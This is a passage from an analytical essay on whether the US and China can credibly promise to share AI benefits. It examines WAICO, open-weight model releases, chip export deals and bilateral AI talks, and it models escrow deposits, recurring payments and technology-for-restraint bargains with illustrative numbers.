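China presents its offer as help for developing countries. In July 2025 it published a non-binding Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for cooperation on infrastructure, open-source technology and training. It also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose aims include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

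China carried out this proposal within a year. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to establish WAICO in Shanghai. Eight more joined soon afterwards, but the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). WAICO aims to widen access but has not yet provided any.

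The next day President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years. He also promised to help 30 countries use MAZU, an AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather, and to develop cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League (Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026)). These are small gifts, with numbers that others can check. If China divided the 5,000 places equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, each would get between seven and eight a year.

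Chinese companies have given away something more valuable, the weights of many of their models. Anyone with suitable computers can download such a model, run it without the company's permission and adapt it. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that allows commercial use and modification. Xi endorsed the practice in his July 2026 speech, calling on countries to encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*).

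Nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have copied, so open models are harder to take back than anything in the American programme except chips already installed abroad. But a company can still withhold its next model. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models, yet in September 2025 it offered the more powerful Qwen3-Max only as a service on its own computers. Older models also lose value as better ones appear, so a country that relied on released weights would keep the models it had but could fall steadily further behind.

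Chinese companies decide which model weights to publish. They don't do so under a government programme, but Beijing could restrict them. American companies publish weights too, including OpenAI, which released two open-weight models in August 2025.

### The talks due by November

The two governments have also made promises to each other. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither side promised to share the benefits. According to the texts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while the Chinese State Council said it would take place in November.

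Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent reported that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails".

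Trump gave no details of the guardrails and did not say when officials would negotiate them. In its account of the meeting, China called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control. So the leaders discussed AI before the end of November, but it is unclear whether their meeting was the promised exchange or officials held a separate one. No source cited here describes a separate session or a joint text on testing methods.

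The incident channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA, and senior officials were still relying mostly on direct contact. The delay is not evidence of bad faith, since Washington and Moscow took about ten weeks to open their hotline after agreeing to it in 1963, and an AI channel needs more preparation. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree which incidents to report to each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work.

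Even a working channel would not share the gains from AI. VOA reported that Trump did not want the United States to share its technological lead with China, and that experts did not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He argued that China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up. In that position, Beijing has less reason to make concessions for a promised share of the gains, and Washington has less reason to offer one.

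The personal tone of the diplomacy is another weakness. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A Chinese official could believe this and still wonder about the next president. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that reduce the need for presidents to step in. The trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, relies less on goodwill because each side can bring back suspended tariffs if the other fails to deliver. Neither side has attached a comparable penalty to its AI promises.

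### The cost of going back on each measure

The table lists what each government or its companies have paid and what would happen if they stopped. The consequences of stopping are estimates, because most of these measures are too new for anyone to have reneged on them.

| Measure | Cost paid already | Cost of reneging | Who would impose it | What a rival can verify | How quickly it can be reversed |
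|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **American AI Exports Program** (sales with public finance) | Administration, plus any subsidy in loans already made | Lost orders and trust | Foreign buyers | The order and published financing, but not private contract terms | A new order could end it at once, but existing loans would usually continue |
| **UAE campus** (chip sales, access to models, promise of more) | Mostly Emirati and company money | Lost sales and Emirati investment | The UAE and American companies | Buildings and power use, but less easily who uses the chips | New licences can stop at once, but installed chips stay |
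| **H200 sales to China** (sales) | None, since the government takes a share | Lost revenue and possible retaliation | Beijing, and Nvidia through lobbying | Licence rules and its own deliveries | Almost immediately |
| **San Francisco Declaration** (promises) | Diplomatic effort | Less help with supply chains | The nine partners | The published text | Almost immediately |
| **Global AI Governance Action Plan** (promises) | Diplomatic effort | Some loss of reputation | Developing countries | The published text | Almost immediately |
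| **WAICO** (promise of wider access) | Founding the organisation | Loss of influence among members | Other members | Membership, and any services it provides | At least a year's notice to leave |
| **Chinese training and weather warnings** (gifts) | Courses and systems delivered so far | Some loss of goodwill | Recipient governments | Places filled and systems working | Future courses can stop at once, but skills stay |
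| **Chinese open-weight models** (gifts by companies) | Development costs and possible lost sales | Lost users if later models are closed | Developers and customers | The files themselves | Released weights never, later models at once |
| **US–China incident channel** (promise) | Talks | The other side may stop reporting | The other government | Whether it receives reports, but not what the sender leaves out | Almost immediately |

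Installed chips, downloaded weights and trained people would remain after a change of policy. A state that stopped sharing would mainly lose business and goodwill, which it could probably do without if it were far ahead of the others.

Chip licences are among the easiest of these measures to observe. The government publishes the rules, and a buyer knows whether its chips have arrived. This helps the buyer see that sharing has stopped, but it does not prevent the licensing state from ending it.

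### CSET's four costs, three years later

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was the first paper to apply Quek's four kinds of cost to AI policy in detail. It covers military AI, "democratic AI" that builds in rights and privacy, and companies' releases of large language models. It aims to help governments and companies communicate their intentions and avoid accidental escalation, not to make a promise to share wealth believable.

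CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down or fails to make good on a promise or threat. That definition fits tied hands but not sunk costs, and CSET's own examples are broader:

- **Tied hands:** AI policy statements, votes in international bodies, and public commitments to test models.
- **Sunk costs:** licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms, and large investments in testing facilities.
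- **Installment costs:** continuing verification of AI systems, and tools that account for how data centres use AI chips.
- **Reducible costs:** investments in models whose workings people can understand better, and work on AI standards.

Policy statements have turned out to be the weakest of these. In October 2023, the month CSET published its brief, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump had campaigned on revoking the order, and he did so on his first day back in office in January 2025. His voters did not punish him for it, so the order had not tied the government's hands. The agreement on human control that Bessent described in November 2026 may not tie them either.

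Licensing also developed differently from CSET's example, in which a government licenses its own country's algorithms. That burdens the government's own industry, which may show foreigners that it takes safety seriously. The American licences of November 2026 instead control what foreigners can do with American chips. They cost Nvidia some sales, which signals that Washington is willing to give up money to limit China, and Beijing would read that as hostility.

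In CSET's chip-accounting example, it also matters who is being monitored. If the leader let others check how its own data centres used their chips, it would bear a continuing cost and reveal something about its conduct. Washington now has reason to check data centres abroad for Chinese customers, but this gives it information about other countries without revealing more about the United States. The two governments' incident channel is closer to what CSET had in mind. If each government built the domestic reporting system that Triolo describes, it would pay for staff every year and accept that the other would hear about some of its failures.

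CSET was right to warn that governments and companies can send signals that contradict each other, and a single government can also contradict itself. Within six days in November, the United States announced a security declaration with partners, restricted chip exports to several countries, agreed to guardrails with China, and threatened American companies that build abroad. Each step had its own explanation, but together they would have made it hard for a partner to judge whether Washington meant to share AI.

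CSET also expected signals about democratic AI to cause friction with partners that did not share democratic values. The American government has since largely avoided this problem by emphasising investment and secure supply chains in its agreements with Gulf monarchies. This makes the agreements easier for the monarchies to accept but less informative about American values.

### Whether joining an institution proves anything

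WAICO could matter more than its first budget if membership made it harder for China to stop sharing. Martin argues that international institutions usually commit their members only weakly, discouraging them from breaking promises but often not enough to stop every member. She cites Brett Ashley Leeds's finding that alliance members broke their commitments in wartime about a quarter of the time. Leeds studied alliances from before 1945, so her result does not contradict Reiter's finding of no clear violations since then.

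In Martin's model, a state decides whether to join an institution. A second state then decides whether to cooperate with the first, which can keep its word or cheat. Reliable states gain more from cooperation than unreliable ones. For example, a reliable state might gain 8 from cooperation and an unreliable one 3, while either would gain 10 from cheating. If the institution can impose a penalty of 4 for cheating, then cheating is worth only 6, so the reliable state keeps its word and the unreliable one cheats.

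If joining requires nothing of a state, both reliable and unreliable states will join, so membership is no evidence of reliability. Suppose a second state gains 5 from cooperating if the new member keeps its word and loses 10 if the member cheats. The second state should cooperate only if it already thinks the member is more than two-thirds likely to be reliable.

A cost of joining can improve matters by showing which states are reliable. At a cost of 7, the reliable state still gains 1 by joining, while the unreliable one would lose 1 and stays out. At 5 both would join, and at 9 neither would, so the institution's designers have to choose the cost carefully. Martin's signal works, unlike the sunk cost in Patell and Guest's model, because the reliable state in Martin's model has a large gain of its own from continued cooperation.

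This result would not hold if the AI lead were very large. If cheating brought 100 instead of 10, it would still be worth 96 after the penalty, and even the reliable state would cheat, no matter how much it had paid to join.

Joining WAICO seems to cost little. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that members contribute to an annual budget and can withdraw by giving at least a year's written notice and paying any contributions they still owe. These rules slow a departure, but a year's dues would hardly matter to a state that expects enormous gains from keeping its AI to itself. The speed with which 37 countries signed or joined also suggests that members had to commit to little.

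Signing a treaty may have little effect on its own. Martin cites Yoram Haftel's study of treaties that protect foreign investment, which found that investment increased only after both governments had ratified a treaty. She also cites Jana von Stein's finding that an International Monetary Fund rule on currency practices did little to constrain the countries that accepted it, most of which would have found it easy to comply anyway.

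China has put more into WAICO than the other members have, because it had to build the organisation, recruit members and host it. This is weak evidence that China means to share, since a China that mainly wanted influence would also build an organisation in Shanghai that brings dozens of governments together around Chinese proposals. A stronger signal would be a rule that other members could use against China, such as one requiring Chinese companies to keep supplying models during a political dispute. Which states support such rules may also be informative, because in Martin's model states that expect to cheat never gain from a higher cost of joining and so have reason to oppose it.

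### Payments with another explanation

Most of the American and Chinese payments have an explanation that does not involve sharing.

The United States is often explicit about its motives. The order behind the AI Exports Program is meant to spread American technology and keep Chinese technology out. The Gulf agreements bring Emirati investment to the United States, and chip sales to China bring in revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Buyers may still gain from these deals, but a government that openly sells chips to make them dependent has signaled that it might exploit that dependence.

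Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights. They have less access to the best chips, so they would struggle to serve the world from their own data centres. A free model can win them users abroad, attract engineers, create demand for Chinese hardware and force American competitors to cut prices. Training courses and weather warnings can win diplomatic support and introduce foreign officials to Chinese suppliers. The Chinese foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by opposing closed groupings and saying that AI should benefit all humanity. That principle also suits China because it is shut out of the American group.

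A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these other motives can weaken a signal. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China means to share AI in the long run. A China that meant to share would allow open releases 90 percent of the time, and a China that wanted only market share would allow them 80 percent of the time. After seeing the releases, the observer should raise its estimate only to about 33 percent. If a China that wanted only market share would allow them just 10 percent of the time, the estimate should rise to about 79 percent. The releases are equally generous in both cases, but they are stronger evidence in the second because a China that wanted only market share would rarely allow them.

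Recipients do not always need to know the provider's motive. A hospital that has downloaded a Chinese model can use it whatever Beijing intended, and an Emirati company can keep using installed chips after American policy changes. The motive matters when a country gives up something, such as its own AI industry, access to a critical mineral, or a rival supplier, because it expects more later.

The most informative evidence would come from a state that kept sharing after it had no other reason to. For example, the United States could let a partner keep buying the best chips even after the partner's companies began taking customers from American ones, or China could let a company publish the weights of a model clearly ahead of every American model. So far, Chinese companies have mostly published weights while trying to catch up, when they have less to lose by giving a model away. Alibaba's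 decision to keep Qwen3-Max closed suggests that at least one of them shares less when it has a more valuable model to sell.

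## Proposals that combine both: deposits, recurring payments and technology transfers

A leading state that wants others to believe its promise can pay now and also accept a penalty later if it breaks the promise. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* shows that mobilising an army does both. The state pays for its troops whatever happens next, and because the troops improve its chances in a war, it has more reason to fight if challenged.

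In one of his examples, a state would rather give up a territory it holds than fight for it, since even the most favourable war would leave it 0.02 worse off than surrendering at once. It then spends an unrecoverable 0.37 on mobilising. Giving up now would leave it 0.37 worse off, while fighting would leave it no more than about 0.05 worse off, because the troops have made a war more winnable. The state will now fight, and an opponent that knows this backs down.

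The same move can lead to war if the state spends too little. A state that does not know how badly its opponent wants the territory may spend only 0.25, which is enough to stop the state from backing down but not enough to make a determined opponent back down.

An AI leader needs a payment that makes it more willing to share later rather than more willing to fight. A payment's effect depends on where the resources go.

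### Burning, depositing and handing over

Suppose a leader backs its promise with computer chips worth 100, and would later gain 80 by breaking the promise. If it destroys the chips, it still gains 80 by breaking the promise, because the chips are gone either way. If it deposits them with a third party that will return them only if it keeps the promise, it would gain 80 but lose 100 by breaking the promise, so it keeps it.

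If the leader gives the chips to its rival, it can't get them back by keeping its promise. But the rival can train its own AI systems on them, so it suffers less if the promise fails and can compete harder with a leader that broke it. If the leader would lose more than 80 from that competition, it again does better by keeping its promise.

A deposit therefore needs a holder that will enforce the terms, and a transfer needs a recipient that can use what it receives. A transfer also delivers part of the benefit immediately, whereas a deposit may give the recipients nothing while the leader keeps its promise. A deposit can support a promise to share, but it cannot replace the sharing.

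### How a deposit would work

Patell and Guest suggest escrow, in which an independent third party holds assets for the parties to an agreement. The United States would hand over money, computing power or other assets and get them back only if it kept its commitments. The deposit would be a reducible cost, the only kind that made threats more credible in Quek's experiment even when the cost was low.

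They have in mind a promise not to threaten other states' survival. For a promise to share benefits, a scheme could work like this:

1. The leader and the recipients agree on ten yearly instalments worth 8 each, and choose a holder that neither side controls.
2. The leader deposits assets worth 100 before the recipients give up anything of their own.
3. Each time the leader delivers an instalment, the holder returns 10.
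4. If an instalment is more than, say, 90 days late, the leader forfeits whatever the holder still has.

At the start, the leader could save 80 by never paying, but it would lose its deposit of 100. After nine instalments, it could save 8 by skipping the last one, but it would lose the 10 still on deposit. At every stage the leader would lose more than it saved by stopping payment, so even a leader that never wanted to share would pay.

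Now suppose the agreement promises a percentage of AI income, and that income turns out ten times as large as expected. The leader would then gain 800 by withholding the instalments and lose its deposit of 100, leaving it 700 ahead. Like a penalty, a deposit has to be at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise.

For a leader that keeps its word, a deposit is cheap compared with a gift of the same size. If the assets would otherwise have earned 4 percent a year, depositing 100 costs the leader 4 in the first year and less in later years as the holder returns the assets. A deposit also avoids the two main weaknesses of audience costs, because it works even if the leader's voters do not care about a broken promise or other states can no longer punish one through diplomacy.

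But the leader also takes a risk, because in the model it loses the deposit if the rival attacks anyway. With the numbers used earlier, it would lose 110 in a conflict instead of 10. The agreement could require the holder to return the assets if the rival attacks, but the holder would then have to judge who started the conflict.

Negotiators would also have to decide what happens to a forfeited deposit. Paying it to the recipients would compensate them, but would also give them a reason to allege breaches that never happened. Destroying it would remove that reason but leave them uncompensated. A late payment is easier to prove than most breaches, so paying the recipients is safer here than in an agreement about the use of force. Even so, the leading state will want more assurance that nobody can fake the evidence as the deposit gets larger.

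The penalty could depend on how serious the breach is. Patell and Guest consider automatic penalties that lock assets for a limited time instead of destroying them. The holder of a deposit could do the same, so that the leader would lose the use of its chips for a few months if it paid a little late, and lose the chips themselves if it refused to pay.

### When to return it, how large to make it, and who could take it back

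Patell and Guest see three difficulties with escrow, one of which is timing. If the holder returns the assets on a fixed date, or when AI reaches a certain level, an exploiter can wait to get them back before breaking its promise. This matters less for a promise with a last instalment, because the assets can be returned after that instalment is paid, when there is nothing left to withhold. For a permanent share of AI income, any return date would leave the later payments unprotected.

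Their preferred remedy is an asset that the leader can leave in escrow indefinitely and still use. The United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and run its models on them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The chips planned for Abu Dhabi would also be within another government's reach, but to serve as a deposit they would need an agreement on what would allow the host to act against them.

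Chips lose value as better ones appear. If the chips in the example lost a third of their value each year, the deposit would fall from 100 to 67 after one year, below the temptation of 80, so the leader would have to keep replacing them. The leader might also hesitate to run its most valuable models in a building that somebody else guards.

The alternative is to hold the deposit for a long fixed period after the leader's AI passes an agreed threshold. This would give the other states a limited time to negotiate a new international order or advance their own AI. The recipients of a promised share could use that time to build on what they had already received. A leader that wanted its assets back early would have reason to claim it had passed the threshold before it had, so outsiders would need to check the claim.

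The size of the deposit is a harder problem, because a deposit large enough to restrain an exploiter that AI has made far richer may be too large for any legislature to approve today. Patell and Guest speculatively suggest depositing things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, though it is hard to know what a future government would give up to keep them. They also suggest increasing the deposit as the American economy grows.

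The leader has to add to its deposit before the gain from breaking the promise exceeds the amount already held. Suppose that gain is 80 this year and doubles every year, and the deposit is 100. If the agreement calls for another 100 next year, the leader will by then gain 160 from a breach and have only 100 at stake, so it would rather break its promise than add to the deposit. The holder must therefore have at least 160 before next year begins. If the leader's income rises faster than the schedule allows for, it could still gain more from a breach than it would lose.

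A dominant leader could still take the deposit back by force. The holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed a breach, so an attacker would have to strike the holder and its main target at the same moment, which is harder than striking one of them. A leader that only wanted to stop sharing would be more likely to put pressure on the holder. It could threaten to cut trade or withdraw military protection, and a friendly government might give way, as Canada did in 1946 when it declined to take Britain's side. The holder therefore needs to be able to withstand a quarrel with the leader, and few states could if the leader's advantage were overwhelming.

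### Payments that continue

With regular payments, recipients start to benefit at once. If the leading state pays 10 a year and stops after six years, they keep 60, whereas they get nothing if it promises 100 in ten years and breaks its word. An early missed payment also gives them warning while they can still respond, for example by restarting their own programmes or cutting off supplies.

A continuing expense can be more convincing than the amount of money suggests, because it can also carry a lasting risk. A state that keeps nuclear weapons at a base abroad, for example, pays for their upkeep and also risks losing control of them. Quek cites a 2007 incident in which the US Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads for 36 hours. An AI leader that ran advanced systems in a partner's country would accept a similar risk, since somebody there might steal the models.

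Bringing nuclear weapons home may also cost nearly as much as deploying them did, whereas a government that stops sending money saves everything it would have sent.

Each payment gives the other side more evidence, but early payments are weak evidence because an exploiter will also pay while it still fears a conflict.

Suppose a rival thinks the leader is equally likely to be sincere or an exploiter. A sincere leader always pays. An exploiter pays 95 percent of the time in any year when it still needs the rival, and 10 percent of the time once it does not. Ten early payments raise the rival's confidence that the leader is sincere from 50 percent to only about 63 percent. A single payment made after the leader no longer needed the rival would raise it from 50 to 91 percent, but by then the rival might be unable to act on what it had learned.

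So a promise to keep paying needs something else to enforce it. The deposit described above could do this by making each missed payment costly. So could an exchange in which the recipient also does something for the leader each year and can stop if the payments stop. Such an exchange lasts only as long as the leader wants what the recipient provides.

### Trading technology for restraint

A rival can provide restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which a country that is behind gives up one line of AI research in exchange for other technology.

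Two states, a leader and a laggard, build up AI knowledge step by step. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. After some unknown number of discoveries, one state will reach transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. The first to do so gains from then on, and the other loses. At the end of each period, the state that is ahead can share knowledge with the other.

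Without an agreement, the leader and the laggard may race until one of them wins. Under the agreement, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard starts research, the agreement ends permanently and both act as they would have without it.

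Both states can gain from this. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard receives a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Accidents are also fewer, because only one state is experimenting and it passes on technology it has already tested.

In one of the draft's numerical examples, each step of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone. Once both states have it, they split the value, so the leader loses 0.45 in every later period for each step it transfers. The leader can't take the knowledge back, which makes this loss a sunk cost. The transfer also ties the leader's hands, because it keeps the laggard strong enough to punish a breach. Mobilisation combines the two signals in the same way.

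### Neither too close nor too far behind

In the same example, the agreement works only when the laggard is exactly two steps behind. If it is one step behind, it has a good enough chance of overtaking the leader that it prefers to race. If it is three or more steps behind, the leader is confident enough of winning that it prefers not to share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

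Higher stakes can make the agreement easier to reach, because a leader that has more to fear from losing will share with a laggard that is further behind. In the example, losing the race reduces a state's payoff by 4 per period. When Stafford and Trager change only this number, from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would never offer one because a race no longer threatens it enough.

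The upper limit on the gap does not apply in every case. If ordinary AI advances are worth little, a distant laggard will give up research even if nobody shares anything with it. If the accidents it might cause would do enough harm, the leader will share however far behind the laggard is. The two-step gap comes from the numbers chosen for the example and is not an estimate for the United States and China. There is no standard unit for measuring a lead in AI, and Stafford and Trager leave that problem to others.

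An agreement could define what the leader owes by requiring it to hand over all its research up to a certain date, or to disclose particular advances on a schedule. A schedule also helps with monitoring. In one extension of the model, the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader promises a transfer at fixed intervals, and the laggard can easily tell whether each one has arrived. But if the leader's research has gone badly and the laggard has caught up, the leader may have nothing new to give, and the agreement will collapse even though nobody has cheated.

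In another extension, the laggard can do research in secret. This sometimes ruins the agreement, but secret research is not worthwhile if the breakthrough is likely to be far off, or if accidents are likely or would be very harmful. Stafford and Trager conclude that these bargains do not require either side to monitor the other perfectly, although they expect real agreements to need some way of detecting large-scale cheating.

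### Why knowledge can work where money fails

If the leader pays the laggard in money, the leader keeps all its discoveries and its lead grows. This weakens the laggard's threat to resume racing, which lowers the maximum the leader is willing to pay.

Suppose that preventing a race is worth 10 to the leader this year, 6 next year, 2 the year after, and nothing from then on, because the laggard will have fallen too far behind. In the third year the laggard sees that the payments are about to end, so it would rather race while it still has a chance. Expecting that race, the leader stops paying in the second year. The laggard foresees this, and by the same reasoning the two sides never make the deal. A single large payment at the start also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

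Technology transfers avoid this problem because they keep the gap between the leader and the laggard constant. In the third year, preventing a race is worth as much to the leader as it was in the first, and the laggard is no less able to start one.

Sharing knowledge does not always have this advantage over paying money. Stafford and Trager find cases in which both kinds of agreement work and others in which only money does. Only sharing knowledge works when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably a long way off. If discoveries come slowly, the payments may last so long that the laggard has no reason to give them up. Money also has the advantage that an unexpected event becomes less likely to restart the race as the gap grows.

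They mention access to an AI system over the internet as another way to compensate the laggard without teaching it how the technology works. Subscriptions, dividends and a global fund would therefore have the same weakness as money in this model, and most offers of AI benefits take these forms. Chips, training and model weights are closer to knowledge, because the recipient can use them to compete.

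The bargain also cannot make the leader share what it gains by winning, which matters a great deal for a promise made before a decisive advantage. Technology sharing can hold a leader to its word only while the race continues. In the model, the leader does not share its last discovery, the one that produces transformative AI, and neither state can do anything after that. The laggard keeps the value of what it has already received but also bears the cost of having lost.

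### The nuclear precedent and the danger of misuse

Stafford and Trager offer the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a real example of their bargain. By late 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a treaty that would bar anyone from passing nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear powers and everyone else, and some were close to being able to build a bomb. The final 1968 text included a commitment to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. About 40 countries can develop nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

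Scholars dispute how much of this the exchange explains. The historian Dane Swango denies that the treaty was such a bargain, because the United States did not commit in 1968 to helping states that renounced the bomb, and it was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of civilian help was essential to winning other states' consent, whatever Washington intended. They acknowledge that American and Soviet protection of allies also discouraged proliferation.

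The NPT is encouraging in one respect, since the nuclear powers already had the bomb when they made their promise. But the states they wanted to restrain could still have built bombs that threatened them. A leading state whose AI let it defeat or ignore whatever others built would not face such a threat.

The nuclear record also shows that recipients can misuse what they receive. Stafford and Trager cite studies suggesting that states given civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue and eventually acquire nuclear weapons. An AI leader has at least as much reason to worry, because hospitals and armies can use the same chips and models. A recipient could also buy weapons with the wealth from a civilian technology. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) include this risk in a model of dual-use transfers, in which weak international institutions give countries a reason to arm.

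The reply is that conditions on the assistance can reduce the danger. Matthew Fuhrmann's study, one of those that found this link, also found that states that joined the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining nonproliferation agreements, and Rebecca Davis Gibbons finds that the prospect of assistance persuaded some states to join. This reply seems fair for technology that needs a continuing supply of fuel, parts or advice, but it is weaker for model weights, since the leader cannot withdraw a file that the recipient has copied.

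### Whether sharing gives away the lead

In Stafford and Trager's agreement, the leader hands over only one older step for each new one, so the transfers do not help the laggard catch up, though a leader may also raise that objection. Without an agreement, the laggard might narrow the gap through its own research. The leader stays ahead under the agreement but gives up part of its commercial advantage, as the loss of 0.45 per step showed.

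Transferring too much technology at once could be dangerous for both sides. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states use a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safe. It finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from using the technology unless it catches up with the leader. In those cases, a transfer that preserves the gap is safer than one that closes it. The finding is less reassuring when the laggard is capable and the rivalry is very hostile.

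The opposite worry is that the leader will move so fast that what it shares soon becomes worthless. If each new step brings a much larger increase in power, a two-step lag that is a small disadvantage now may later become hopeless. The model includes this effect only in the final breakthrough, and the agreement is harder to sustain when any one discovery is likely to be that breakthrough. In the numerical example, the leader takes an average of 25 periods of research to reach transformative AI, which gives the laggard a long time to benefit. If the leader expected to get there within two or three periods, it would have little reason to keep sharing, and the laggard would have little reason to trust it.

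The laggard's threat may also fade because research is hard to resume once it has stopped. The model assumes that a state can resume in the next period as if it had never stopped, but in practice its researchers would find other work and its equipment would age. Britain, which built no plants of its own while it worked on the American atomic project, did not test a bomb until 1952. Stafford and Trager suggest that an agreement could allow the laggard to work in related areas, as long as this did not bring it too close to the prohibited technology. That would preserve some of its skills, but it would also make prohibited research easier to hide.

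### The three designs compared

| Design | What the other side can observe at the start | What still binds the leader once it no longer needs the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **Deposit** | The assets, the holder and the terms, but not how much the leader will one day gain by forfeiting them | The deposit, if it still exceeds that gain and the leader can't seize it |
| **Recurring payments** | The first payments, while later ones remain a promise | Nothing in the payments themselves, so a deposit or another penalty has to enforce them |
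| **Technology transfer** | What has arrived and whether it works, but not everything the leader has kept back | Nothing after a decisive breakthrough, although the recipient keeps what it has |

Only the deposit could still restrain a leader with a decisive advantage, and its main weakness is that it may be too small. Holding chips abroad may make the deposit grow with the promise. Suppose a leader has computing capacity worth 1,000 and promises other countries the use of a tenth of it, or 100. It keeps chips worth 150 in countries it does not control, and those countries may seize them if it stops sharing. By breaking the promise, the leader would regain the use of 100 but lose 150. If its total capacity grows to 5,000 and all the new chips are at home, the promised tenth is worth 500, but the leader would still lose only 150 by keeping it. If it always holds 15 percent of its capacity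 abroad, it would lose 750.

This arrangement would combine all three designs. The recipients would use some of the computing power every year, hold a deposit in case the leader broke its promise, and have their engineers learn to run the equipment. They would need to know the leader's total capacity as well as the capacity they hosted, so they would have to inspect the leader's domestic data centres or at least estimate their capacity. The leader would also have to trust the recipients with the chips, which would rule out a rival, and the recipients would have to be independent enough to seize them, which many of the leader's allies would not be.
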